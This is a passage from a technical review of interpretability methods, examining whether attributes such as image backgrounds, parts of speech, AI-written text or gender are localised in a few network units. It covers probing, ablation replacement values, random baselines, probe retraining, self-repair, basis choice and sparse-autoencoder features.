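| Bottom 20% | 21.5% | 87.2% |
| Bottom 10% | 15.8% | 80.6% |

With the original probe, accuracy is 54 points higher using the top 10% of dimensions than using the bottom 10%. A new probe reduces the gap to 8.5 points. Most of the original gap therefore arose because the original probe put little weight on the bottom dimensions, not because they lacked information. The 2018 paper concludes that the information is distributed across the network, but unevenly.

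Assigning each word its most common part of speech gives 91.6% accuracy, slightly more than the best of these reduced sets, the top 20% with a new probe. The probes could therefore be recognising individual words instead of grammar, and high accuracy from a small set doesn't show which of the two its dimensions encode.

The same study also tested removal, but it ranked dimensions by how similarly they behave in separately trained networks. Zeroing the top 50 lowered BLEU, a score for translation quality out of 100, by 15 to 20 points, while zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by 0.5. Removing dimensions in order of their importance for parts of speech harmed translation less. Because the keep and removal tests used different rankings, their results describe different units and can't be combined into one estimate of spread.

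Durrani and colleagues later added random sets to the comparison, keeping 20% of the hidden dimensions in BERT and other models without retraining the probe. For parts of speech in BERT, accuracy was 90% with the top 20%, 28% with a random 20% and 17% with the bottom 20%. For syntactic category, a more complex property, the figures were 75%, 71% and 59%. The top dimensions beat random ones by only four points there, which they attribute to the information being more redundant and spread across more dimensions.

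*Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) looked for the smallest set of BERT's 9,984 dimensions that let a newly trained probe reach 97% of the accuracy obtained with all of them. Tagging parts of speech required 290 dimensions and grouping words into phrases required 750, but judging the sentiment of a sentence required only 30, and judging whether two questions mean the same thing required only ten.

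Fine-tuning likely explains the very small sets. For the sentence tasks, the researchers first fine-tuned BERT on the task, which could have concentrated the answer in a few dimensions. They used BERT without fine-tuning for the word tasks. A fine-tuned classifier may concentrate its label in ten dimensions without doing the same for a spurious attribute, since it isn't trained to output the attribute.

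The 2020 study also grouped dimensions with correlated activations and kept one random member of each group. In BERT, this removed 85% of the dimensions without reducing average accuracy, so about 1,500 dimensions are enough for these tasks. The other 8,500 are not necessarily copies, because the grouping merged dimensions whose average correlation was only about 0.3, and a correlation of 0.3 means 9% shared variance. The study did not test removing the top-ranked dimensions.

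### AI-written text in frozen BERT

Blicharz and Grunwald ran both kinds of test on 7,500 texts for each of six text generators. Half the texts were human-written passages, and the other half were AI texts generated from such passages, so the two halves covered the same subjects. "Frozen" means that BERT received no training on the detection task. Their procedure was:

1. Run each text through BERT and record 768 hidden dimensions in each of the 12 layers, at the position that summarises the text. This gives 9,216 dimensions.
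2. Train a probe with an L1 penalty on 15 different splits of the data, and select the dimensions with nonzero weights in each split.
3. Call a dimension stable if at least 12 of the 15 probes select it.
4. Train a second probe, with an L2 penalty, on all 9,216 dimensions and hold it fixed while changing its inputs.

On average, 67% to 76% of the dimensions selected in either of two splits were selected in both, depending on the generator, compared with less than 1% expected by chance. Between 45 and 62 dimensions were stable for each generator.

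The table shows the detector's accuracy. The figures for stable dimensions with the original probe are derived from the published differences between the two versions of the keep test.

| Text generator | All dimensions | Stable only, new probe | Stable only, original probe | Points lost by averaging out the selected set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98.8% | 97.2% | 96.8% | 0.03 |
| GPT-2 | 95.9% | 91.3% | 87.7% | 0.11 |
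| MPT | 97.2% | 94.4% | 89.7% | 0.05 |
| Mistral | 97.1% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 0.10 |
| LLaMA | 98.6% | 96.0% | 94.9% | 0.11 |
| Cohere | 90.5% | 86.5% | 82.1% | 1.06 |

Keeping under 1% of the dimensions preserves most of the accuracy, although the error rate at least doubles for five of the six generators. For GPT-4, it rises from 1.2% to 2.8%. The study did not test keeping the same number of random dimensions, which might also do well. Fan and colleagues found that 100 random BERT dimensions were enough to identify parts of speech with 92% accuracy.

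The removal test took the set of 53 to 92 dimensions from each split and replaced each dimension with its average. For five generators, this changed the result on fewer than two of the 1,500 test texts. For Cohere, it caused about 16 more errors, while replacing random sets caused about one. Blicharz and Grunwald suggest that the information about Cohere is partly localised. Cohere also had the lowest accuracy before removal, so more of its texts probably lie near the decision boundary, like the minority images in Waterbirds.

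Redundancy is likely in this setup because each BERT layer adds its output to its input, so a dimension tends to resemble the same dimension one layer earlier. The 2020 redundancy study found that about 95% of its tighter groups contained only dimensions from the same layer or neighbouring ones. A probe that reads all 12 layers at once therefore has several similar versions of many signals, and its L2 penalty favours spreading weight across them. Blicharz and Grunwald also edited stored activations, so a change in layer 1 had no effect on layers 2 to 12. Their test therefore shows which dimensions the probe can do without, but not how BERT would respond if those dimensions changed while it was running.

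The count depends heavily on how dimensions are ranked. Blicharz and Grunwald also selected dimensions that individually separate human from AI text with an AUC of at least 0.7, in either direction. This gave 784 dimensions instead of 61 for MPT and 491 instead of 74 for GPT-4, but only 38 instead of 72 for Cohere. The two methods had only 5% to 19% of their combined list in common.

Averaging out the 784 MPT dimensions appears to lower accuracy by 6.9 points, compared with 0.05 for the 61 that the L1 probe selected. One sentence in the paper describes this comparison as a keep test, but its L1 figures exactly match those from the removal test, so both results almost certainly come from removals. If so, the information about MPT is widespread but limited, because removing 8.5% of the dimensions noticeably lowers accuracy. A comparison with 784 random dimensions would show how much of the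 drop depends on which dimensions are removed.

### Transplanting activations instead of averaging them

Replacing activations with an average removes information but doesn't supply evidence for the opposite answer, so Blicharz and Grunwald copied the selected dimensions' activations from an AI text into a human text on the same kind of subject. They counted a flip if the probe's answer changed from "human" to "AI". They also did the reverse.

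| Text generator | Human to AI, selected set | Human to AI, random set | AI to human, selected set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.23% | 0.08% | 0.65% |
| GPT-2 | 3.13% | 0.32% | 2.41% |
| MPT | 1.52% | 0.14% | 1.36% |
| Mistral | 1.73% | 0.12% | 1.35% |
| LLaMA | 1.07% | 0.11% | 0.92% |
| Cohere | 8.15% | 0.79% | 5.74% |

The selected sets flip 10 to 16 times as many human texts as random sets of the same size, so these dimensions influence the probe much more than typical ones. But between 92% and 99% of human texts kept their original label, because the other 9,100 or so dimensions still pointed to "human" and usually outweighed the transplant. This test is therefore too weak to support Blicharz and Grunwald's claim that the selected dimensions are sufficient to drive the probe's AI predictions. The keep test is better evidence of sufficiency.

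In one example with Cohere, transplanting 62 activations into a human-written news article raised the probe's probability of "AI" from 0.7% to 65.4%. The same procedure flipped 47 of 750 human texts.

The flip rate also grew roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions. For Cohere, it was 0.13% with 1 dimension, 0.99% with 10, 2.02% with 20 and 5.43% with 50. If a few dimensions held most of the signal, the first 10 would have produced most of the flips. The influence is therefore spread out even among the selected dimensions.

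The stable dimensions differ between generators. For the four instruction-tuned generators, 30% to 36% of these dimensions were in BERT's last layer, compared with 13% for GPT-2 and 4% for MPT, neither of which was instruction-tuned. The tuned and untuned generators shared very few stable dimensions. Blicharz and Grunwald treat an effect of instruction tuning as a working hypothesis because only two of the generators were untuned.

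They also tested whether the selected dimensions work on text from new generators. Dimensions chosen using four generator families identified texts from a fifth with 76.3% to 93.7% accuracy, compared with 88.6% to 99.7% using all dimensions. A fixed set is therefore still useful on a new family, but it leaves out clues specific to that family.

Some of the selected dimensions might encode a superficial clue. Among four simple text statistics, average word length usually correlated most strongly with a stable dimension. The strongest correlation for each generator had an absolute value between 0.41 and 0.54, which leaves at least 71% of that dimension's variance unexplained. Longer words went with higher activation for some generators and lower activation for others. Word length may contribute to detection, but it explains only a small part of what these dimensions encode.

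### Why the curves have different shapes

A keep curve plots accuracy against the number of top-ranked units kept. It usually rises steeply at first because the best units come first. It would level off even if all the units were equally good, as in the artificial layer of 100 noisy units, because there is less noise left for each new unit to average away. Similarly, a removal curve often starts flat because the classifier begins with more units than it needs.

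If all N units are interchangeable, removing any n of them leaves the same accuracy as keeping any N − n. The removal curve is then the keep curve reversed, and top-ranked, random and bottom-ranked sets of the same size give the same accuracy. Differences in accuracy between these sets show how much more some units matter than others.

Real image networks come fairly close to this for some tasks. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2023) trained new probes on random subsets of the 2,048 dimensions in the last hidden layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, a random 20% of the dimensions came within 5% of the full accuracy, and the results barely changed from one random subset to the next. A random 10% contains, on average, only two of any 20 dimensions, so accuracy that stays high across most such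 subsets can't depend on 20 particular dimensions being present.

The share of dimensions needed to reach 90% of the full accuracy varied greatly between tasks. A random subset had to contain about 10% of the dimensions for CIFAR-10, 50% for CIFAR-100, and 80% for a dataset of 102 kinds of flower. Nanda and colleagues suggest that tasks with more classes may need more dimensions. These figures are for image classes, and a background attribute with only two values might need fewer dimensions. Still, the same layer can look highly redundant for one property and much less so for another.

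The independent case also gives a prediction for removal. Let z be the value for which Φ(z) equals the accuracy. If the units have independent bell-curve noise and the classifier weights them well, each unit adds a fixed amount to z², so

z²(all) = z²(selected) + z²(rest)

For GPT-4 texts in BERT, z is 2.26 with all dimensions and 1.91 with the stable ones. The remaining dimensions should have z² = 5.09 − 3.65 = 1.44, which gives z = 1.20 and an accuracy of 88.5%. The table applies the same calculation to other results. The calculation is approximate because the sets of dimensions the BERT study removed differ slightly from those it kept.

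| Property | All units | Selected units alone | Rest, if independent | Rest, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ski resorts in VGG-16 | 81.4% | 77.7% | 67.9% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4 texts in BERT | 98.8% | 97.2% | 88.5% | 98.8% |
| GPT-2 texts in BERT | 95.9% | 91.3% | 86.1% | 95.8% |
| Cohere texts in BERT | 90.5% | 86.5% | 76.0% | 89.4% |

In BERT, the remaining dimensions retain much more accuracy than they would if the dimensions were independent. They must repeat much of the information in the selected set, so counting only a short list of dimensions underestimates how widely that information is spread.

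In VGG-16, the remaining channels do worse than predicted. Either they contribute little without the 20 selected channels, or they still distinguish ski resorts but no longer raise the ski resort score above the scores of the other 364 classes. In the second case, a new probe could recover some of the lost accuracy.

The two tests are therefore most informative together. High accuracy with only the selected units and low accuracy without them suggests that the classifier depends on a small group. High accuracy in both tests means that the group is only one of several that are sufficient. Low accuracy in both means that the selected units are necessary but not sufficient, as with the general neurons in Llama-7B that nearly every prediction depends on. If accuracy is low with only the selected units and removing them changes little, either the ranking missed the important units or the information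 is spread too widely for any small group to matter.

A small necessary group can contain redundancy, as the six neurons for "an" do. Removing all six shifts the model's next-word probabilities by 4.56, but removing any one makes almost no difference. Shilov and colleagues found that keeping only the strongest neuron reduces the shift to 0.68, and that keeping one partner as well reduces it to 0.07, about the same as keeping all six. Removing the strongest and its partner from the full group raises the shift to 0.65, and removing a third neuron raises it to 2.20.

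Some small groups are less redundant. In the same model, removing one neuron from a group that copies names from earlier in a text raised the shift from 0.05 to 7.37.

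## What does an ablation result prove about where an attribute is stored?

A large effect from removing a unit doesn't by itself prove that the unit stores the attribute. Researchers remove a unit by replacing its output with another number, because the next layer still needs an input from it, and the damage depends partly on the number they choose. What the result proves also depends on what they compare the damage with, and on whether they let a probe or the network adapt afterwards.

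### The replacement value

Suppose a unit's activation a is 5.5 over water and 4.5 over land, with an average of 5. A later unit outputs max(0, a + f − 3), where f is +1 for a duck-like bill and −1 for any other. The table shows the later unit's output for three ways of removing the first unit.

| Value given to the first unit | Water, duck-like bill | Water, other bill | Land, duck-like bill | Land, other bill |
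|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Its average, 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Its activation for the other background | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

Zeroing the first unit also removes the bill signal, although that unit carries no information about bills. The same would happen if the unit's value were always 5 and it carried no information about anything. Replacing the unit with its average leaves the bill signal intact and erases only the background signal, which depends on the unit's variation. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads, explains that zero ablation removes both a component's average and its variation, while mean ablation removes only the variation.

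Some language models contain extreme versions of this unit. A few hidden dimensions reach "massive" activations at certain word positions, above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, set these activations to zero or to their average and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text:

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to their average |
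|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Zeroing the very large activations in LLaMA-2-7B ruins the model, but replacing them with a constant leaves it working equally well. Its performance depends on these activations being large, not on their small variations. A removal test that used only zeros would therefore rank them among the most important activations for any attribute. Zeroing them does little harm in Gemma-2-9B and Phi-4, and Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which models will break.

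Comparing the result with that of ablating random units doesn't expose the problem. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), which first described the effect, also zeroed the same number of activations of about median size and found no loss of performance. Image classifiers can show a similar contrast. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026), zeroing the four dominant activations in a small vision transformer lowered accuracy from 71.9% to 59.4%, while zeroing four random ones lowered it to 71.7%. That contrast alone can't show whether the four dominant activations carry information or only hold a value that later layers rely on.

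Setting units to their average (mean ablation) can do more damage than setting them to zero (zero ablation). *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) found this in image classifiers. A likely reason is that units in these networks output exactly zero for many inputs, so zero is a normal value for them and the average is not. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026), mean ablation gave more variable results than zero ablation, and in GKnow it did more damage to Olmo's factual answers.

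A third option is to copy the activation from another input, as *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) does in its main analysis because zeros and averages can both push activations outside their normal range. If the two images show the same bird on different backgrounds, the swap changes only the unit's information about the background. But it replaces that information with evidence for the opposite background rather than removing it, as the last row of the first table shows. The swap can therefore change more predictions than erasing the attribute would.

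The choice of replacement value sometimes matters little. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter most for a set of school maths problems. Performance fell by 40.6 when zeros were the replacement and by 36.3 when averages were, a difference within the variation between samples. When two replacement values give such similar results, there is less reason to worry about the effect of either one.

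### Compared with what?

Removing any large enough set of units harms a network, so the damage from removing a selected set is little evidence of where an attribute is stored unless researchers compare it with the damage from removing other units.

Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, masked neurons in Llama-3.2-3B while it rated the toxicity or sentiment of texts. They chose the neurons in each layer that had the highest activations while the model wrote its answer. Masking ten per layer, or 280 in total, clearly reduced the model's agreement with human ratings but hardly affected its accuracy on science questions. Masking ten random neurons per layer did little to either. Masking 30 or more per layer substantially lowered science accuracy, whether the neurons were selected or random.

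Kamruzzaman and colleagues conclude that 30 neurons per layer is more than the number specific to the task. The random masking doesn't support this, because most randomly chosen neurons would not be task-specific whether each layer had ten task-specific neurons or 500. It shows how many neurons the model can lose before it starts to fail in general. Beyond that point, a drop in toxicity ratings is weak evidence about toxicity.

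The comparison at ten neurons per layer also has a weakness, because the random neurons match the selected ones in number but not in activation. Masking a nearly inactive neuron changes almost nothing, so masking the selected neurons could do more damage just because they are more active. The intact science scores are evidence against this explanation, since masking highly active general neurons would probably have lowered them. None of these neurons was selected for a demographic attribute, so the test provides no evidence about where such an attribute is stored.

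Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) quantify the same pattern in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, they found the hidden dimensions in seven language models that responded most differently to correct and incorrect sentences. They then removed these dimensions and measured how often the model still preferred the correct sentence. The table shows the average drop in this rate, in percentage points.

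| Dimensions removed | Replacement | Selected | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Zero | 5.34 | 0.97 |
| 1% | Zero | 7.61 | 1.68 |
| 1% | Average | 7.88 | 5.82 |
| 5% | Zero | 15.17 | 12.72 |

Ablating the 5% sets does the most damage but is the least informative, because ablating random sets does nearly as much. Someone who saw only the "selected" column would conclude that the 5% sets were the most informative.

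The third row shows that the baseline also depends on the replacement value. Kryvosheieva and colleagues used a single average for all dimensions in all layers, which can be an abnormal value for most of them. In five of the seven models this average was almost zero, so "mean ablation" was practically the same as zero ablation. The rise in random damage from 1.68 to 5.82 points must therefore come mostly from the other two models, GPT-2 XL and Gemma, with a rise of roughly 14 points in each.

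A single random set isn't enough for a comparison. *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (2026) zeroed 140 channels in an image model that seemed to respond to a visual illusion, which reduced the measured response by 43.8%. The paper then zeroed 500 random sets of 140 channels. These reduced the response by 4.7% on average, but the middle 95% of results ranged from a 28.2% reduction to a 21.4% increase. A comparison with just one of these sets could have greatly understated or overstated how much the selected channels differ from random ones.

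With N random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(N + 1), reached when the selected set beats them all. With the ten sets used for the attention heads in CLIP, the p-value can't be lower than about 9%.

A stricter baseline also matches the size of the disturbance. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) does this for whole blocks of layers in an image model, using substitute disturbances that have the same overall size and position as the ablation but are unrelated to what the block computed. The equivalent for single units is to draw random units from the same layer whose activations vary about as much as the selected units' activations.

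### Training a new probe

After removing units, researchers often check whether a probe can still detect the attribute. If they reuse a probe trained before the removal and it fails, the attribute may still be there in a form that this probe can't detect.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example in which two identical coordinates encode an attribute. Deleting the one that a probe uses disables that probe, but a new probe can use the other. The network's accuracy can collapse if its later layers use the deleted coordinate, or survive if they use the other. The information remains in both cases, so neither result tests whether the network needs the attribute.

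The problem arises only when the fixed probe fails. In the frozen-BERT study, that probe lost almost no accuracy, which shows that the information remained.

Jiang tested this on small networks with 128 hidden dimensions per layer, covering five architectures and three tasks: tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones, combining permutations, and tracking how deeply brackets are nested. After Jiang removed the direction that the probe used, rather than single units, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs.

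Jiang then kept deleting the new probe's direction and training another probe until the probe did no better than chance or 100 directions were gone. The average number of deletions for each combination of task and architecture was between 66 and 100, and 12 of the 15 combinations reached the 100-direction limit. In two larger pretrained models with 768 dimensions, only 4 of 16 runs reached chance within 256 deletions.

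Deleting more directions reversed the conclusion about whether the networks needed the property. For the odd-or-even and permutation tasks, deleting one direction removed at most 4.9% of the accuracy above chance. Deleting the full set removed between 78% and 98% in nine of the ten combinations, while deleting random sets of the same size removed at most 4%. The test was less clear for brackets, because deleting 100 random directions out of 128 also greatly reduced accuracy. Deleting 32 of the probe's directions removed 83% of the transformer's above-chance accuracy, while deleting 32 random ones removed 4%.

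The 66 to 100 deletions measure how many steps this particular procedure takes, not how many dimensions the property occupies. For a two-valued property such as odd or even, deleting the direction that joins the average activations of the two groups is enough to defeat a linear probe. This makes the averages equal, and a linear probe trained in the usual way then does no better than guessing. A probe usually learns a different direction, because training also adjusts it to cancel noise. Deleting that direction leaves part of the difference between the averages, so more deletions are needed.

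Even when a probe falls to chance, the network may still use the attribute. In one run on the odd-or-even task, a new probe fell to 51.4% after 23 deletions, yet the network lost no accuracy. The network may have read the attribute nonlinearly or recomputed it elsewhere. Jiang's erasure covers only linear probes, and a nonlinear probe might have succeeded.

For a claim about units, the equivalent check is Gurnee and colleagues' cycle of deleting neurons and probing again.

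### Letting the network recover

A probe is small, and the rest of the network might also adapt if retrained. Damage that remains after retraining seems to be stronger evidence that the removed parts were irreplaceable.

Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, tested this in three convolutional networks. They removed individual weights rather than whole units, despite the title. They sorted all of a network's weights by size, divided them into ten equal groups, set one group to zero, and retrained the others for 20 passes through the data while holding the removed weights at zero.

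The networks recovered from losing any group except the largest 10% of weights. When Chen and colleagues divided that group more finely, the lasting damage in the two ResNets came from a narrow band around the top 0.1%, and they recovered almost fully from losing any other band. The paper is inconsistent about the size of the damage. In its summary, removing the top 10% leaves the networks 10 to 20% below the baseline, but in its results both ResNets fall to about chance on CIFAR-10.

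Chen and colleagues warn that zeroing the largest weights removes much of the network's capacity, so the failure to recover may not reflect anything those weights had learned. All ten groups were the same size, so the number of weights can't explain the failure. But large weights may be concentrated in a few small layers, and zeroing most of one layer could block the signal to later layers. The paper gives no estimates of variation between runs, which makes the narrow band harder to trust.

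Ranking weights by size can't show which ones encode a particular attribute, because the ranking is the same whether the researcher is looking for backgrounds, bills or gender. Chen and colleagues measured only overall accuracy, and the damage could have affected every feature the networks use. In their data, size isn't a good guide to general importance either. Among the top 10% of weights by size, at most about a quarter were also in the top 10% by effect on accuracy, compared with the tenth expected by chance.

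Recovery after retraining is also ambiguous. A network that regains its accuracy may have had spare copies of what it lost, or it may have relearned it from the training images. Relearning is a practical concern for a spurious attribute, because the shortcut still improves accuracy on skewed training images. Researchers should therefore also measure worst-group accuracy after retraining.

### Apparent self-repair

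When researchers remove one component of a language model, later components often change their output in a way that partly restores the prediction, even without retraining. This is usually called self-repair. If it is common, removal tests will underestimate how much a unit contributes.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the later components were already opposing the removed one, and that removing it ends their opposition rather than triggering a repair. The paper calls such components counterweights.

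Suppose one unit adds 3 to the "waterbird" score when the background is water, and a later unit that reads its output acts as a counterweight by subtracting 1. Removing the first unit changes the second unit's contribution from −1 to 0. If the second unit were a backup instead, its contribution would rise from 0 to 1. In both cases, the second unit's contribution rises by 1 and the total score falls by 2, but only a backup preserves some of the background's effect on the score.

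To tell the two apart, Ahmad and colleagues changed the first component gradually. They expressed each replacement value v as a dose:

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here m is the midpoint between the component's activations on an input and its opposite, and Δ is the activation on the opposite minus the activation on the input. A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 sets it to the midpoint, and −1 replaces it with the activation on the opposite input. A counterweight should change linearly with the dose, while a backup should stay flat until the signal is nearly gone.

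Four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged factual statements true or false. One or two neurons in each model accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. Of 81 later neurons and other directions, 68 responded to the dose in line with the formula, 52 as counterweights and 16 as "relays" that pass the signal on. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the responses at the doses halfway between, with a typical error of 9% of each direction's range. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B lowered the correct verdict's lead by 2.1 at first, but raised it by 3.9 once the researchers had reversed the signal.

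The straight lines are good evidence for standing opposition in this setting, which is one task at one word position. The 52-to-16 ratio isn't typical of whole models, because Ahmad and colleagues chose directions whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. They accept that a component that is inactive in the intact model and switches on after a removal would be a real backup, and their results don't rule out such components elsewhere. *Size-Matched Nulls* found that compensation in MambaVision depends on what the removed block had computed, not on the size of the disturbance, which either standing opposition or a real backup could explain.

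By the dose formula, zeroing the unit that averages 5 is a dose of −10 for a water image and +10 for a land image. Both images end up far beyond any real land image, and both doses are far outside the range from −1 to 1 where Ahmad and colleagues found straight lines. Replacing the unit with its average is a dose of 0 for both images. Mean ablation doesn't always give such small doses, because inputs differ. In the four language models, it reached doses as large as 5.1.

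### A protocol for claiming that an attribute sits in certain units

To support a claim such as "these 20 channels hold the background", a study would need to:

1. Choose the channels on one set of images and test them on another, in which every bird appears equally often on each background.
2. Replace each channel with its own average over those images, then with its activation for the same bird on the other background. State which images the average covers, and report zeros as well if they give a different answer.
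3. Repeat the removal with several hundred random sets from the same layer, matched for number and for how much their activations vary.
4. Train a new background probe on the remaining channels. It should fall close to chance, while a new probe on the 20 alone should do well.
5. Check that predictions no longer depend on the background, and that accuracy on the birds and on unrelated classes holds up.
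6. Try intermediate replacement values and watch the later units, to see whether any of them compensates.
7. Retrain on the original skewed images if the aim is a lasting repair, and measure worst-group accuracy again.

If step 5 succeeds but the new probe in step 4 can still predict the background from the remaining channels, the result supports only the weaker claim that the classifier uses the 20 channels.

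There seems to be no survey of which of these choices papers leave out. In work on spurious attributes, the clearest gap is the random baseline. It is missing from the Waterbirds channel experiment, Islam and colleagues' work on texture and shape channels, and You, Nikeghbal and Diesner's work on gender neurons. The next most common omission is probably training new probes after removal, since most of these studies measure only how the network's predictions change.

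## Does the spread depend on treating single neurons as the axes?

Most of the counts so far describe a layer one unit at a time, using the units as the axes, or basis, for its activations. An attribute can lie along a single direction in a layer and still affect every unit. In the artificial layer of 100 noisy units, the background moves all 100 units up or down together, along a single direction.

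The participation ratio measures how many axes a direction uses. If the direction has weight wⱼ on unit j, the ratio is

PR = (Σ wⱼ²)² / Σ wⱼ⁴

The table gives its value for several directions in a layer of 768 units, the size of BERT's hidden layers.

| Weights | Participation ratio |
|---|---|
| All on one unit | 1 |
| 0.8 on one unit and 0.6 on another | 1.85 |
| Half the squared weight on one unit, the rest shared equally by the other 767 | 4.0 |
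| A random direction | about 257 |
| Equal weights on all 768 units | 768 |

In the second row, the squared weights add up to 1 and the squares of those values add up to 0.54, so the ratio is 1/0.54, or 1.85. In the third row, all 768 units carry some of the attribute, and silencing the strongest one would leave half the squared weight in place, but the ratio is only 4 because it gives little weight to small contributions.

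The ratio also depends on which direction is used to represent the attribute. In the earlier pair of units, A equals the background plus noise, and B equals the same noise alone. The difference between the averages for water and land lies entirely along A, so its ratio is 1. A probe that subtracts B from A has a ratio of 2.

### Turning the axes

In the second row, rotating the axes so that one points along the direction changes the weights from 0.8 and 0.6 to 1 and 0, and the ratio from 1.85 to 1. The rotation changes only how the activations are described.

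The effect on the 100-unit layer is larger. Suppose the first new axis runs along the direction in which all the units rise together. The background then has a value of ±10 on that axis, with the same noise of 3 as before, and the other 99 axes contain only noise. A probe on the first axis alone is right 99.96% of the time, an accuracy that originally required all 100 units. Reaching 95% accuracy now takes one axis instead of 25 units, and falling below 95% takes one deletion instead of 76.

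For any attribute with two values, a researcher can rotate the axes until the difference between the two averages lies along one of them. A count of 1 on axes chosen that way is true by construction, so it does not prove that the background was encoded in one place. The spread is informative only if there is some reason, independent of the attribute, to prefer one set of axes.

### When do the neurons have a special status?

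A nonlinearity applied to each neuron separately gives a reason to treat single neurons as the axes. If two neurons receive the inputs 1 and −1, and each outputs max(0, input), the outputs are 1 and 0. If the axes are rotated by 45° before this step and rotated back afterwards, the outputs are 1 and −1, so the network computes something different. The neurons' axes are therefore part of the network's design. The same applies to a convolutional network's channels where a nonlinearity acts on each of them.

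By contrast, a transformer's hidden dimensions describe a running total called the residual stream. Each layer reads from and adds to this total through weighted sums, so rotating the stream's axes and adjusting all those weights to match leaves the computation unchanged. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, did this to a trained language model with 200 million parameters, after replacing the one step that treated the dimensions separately. A random rotation changed the prediction error much less than retraining the model from a different random start did. Rotation could therefore change the number of hidden dimensions found to encode gender without changing the model's behavior.

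In practice, the hidden dimensions of an ordinarily trained transformer are not quite arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues measured the kurtosis of the activations, which equals the number of dimensions divided by the participation ratio when the values average zero. Random axes should give a kurtosis of 3, so a random direction uses about a third of the axes. The rotated activations had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3, but that of the original activations was far higher, and 20 to 60 of the 1,280 dimensions in a typical layer reached extreme values. Models trained with random rotations built in learned equally well, so transformers do not need special axes in the residual stream.

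The likely cause is Adam, a standard training algorithm that scales the update to each weight separately. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* reports that the special axes disappeared in a 12-million-parameter model when a simpler algorithm replaced Adam. However, the extreme values don't show that attributes such as gender line up with single dimensions.

The number of units needed for a task can depend heavily on whether they are neurons or hidden dimensions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* compares the two in Llama-3.1-8B on a grammar task, choosing "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". It keeps the highest-ranked units and sets the others to their averages. Reaching the same performance took about 100 times fewer feed-forward neurons, recorded just after the nonlinearity, than dimensions of the same layers' outputs, which are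 weighted sums of those neurons. With a better ranking method, about 200 neurons were nearly sufficient for the task, and removing them nearly eliminated the model's ability to do it. The number of different neurons may be lower, because the paper counts a neuron separately at each word position.

A wide spread over the hidden dimensions of BERT or Gemma is therefore weaker evidence about the network than a wide spread over feed-forward neurons or channels.

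### Sparse autoencoders

The sparse autoencoders mentioned earlier learn a new set of axes for a layer without any labels for the attribute. Each one rewrites an activation vector x as

x = Σ fᵢ vᵢ + b + ε

where each feature i has a fixed direction vᵢ and an activation fᵢ, b is a constant and ε is the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Training makes ε small while keeping most of the fᵢ at zero for any one input. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used one to extract interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. An autoencoder usually has many more features than the layer has dimensions, so it can give separate features to the overlapping directions of a layer in superposition. Zeroing a feature subtracts fᵢvᵢ from the activations, which can change every hidden dimension at once.

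### Removing features or single dimensions on Bias in Bios

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of removal on a spurious attribute. They trained a linear classifier on a language model's activations to tell professors' biographies from nurses'. In the training set, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

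Marks and colleagues' method, SHIFT, ranks features by their effect on the classifier, and a person then inspects the top ones and decides which are irrelevant to the job. They rejected 55 of 67 features in Pythia-70M and 43 of 46 in Gemma-2-2B, and set them to zero. As a comparison, they used the balanced labels to find the features or "neurons" most responsible for predicting gender and removed the same number of each, setting features to zero and neurons to their averages. In the table, the gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender (professor for men, nurse for women). A classifier that ignores gender would score 50%.

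| Model and units removed | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, none | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Pythia, 55 features chosen by a person | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Pythia, 55 features chosen with labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Pythia, 55 neurons chosen with labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Gemma, none | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% |
| Gemma, 43 features chosen by a person | 76.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
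| Gemma, 43 features chosen with labels | 80.8% | 53.7% | 56.7% |
| Gemma, 43 neurons chosen with labels | 65.1% | 84.3% | 5.6% |

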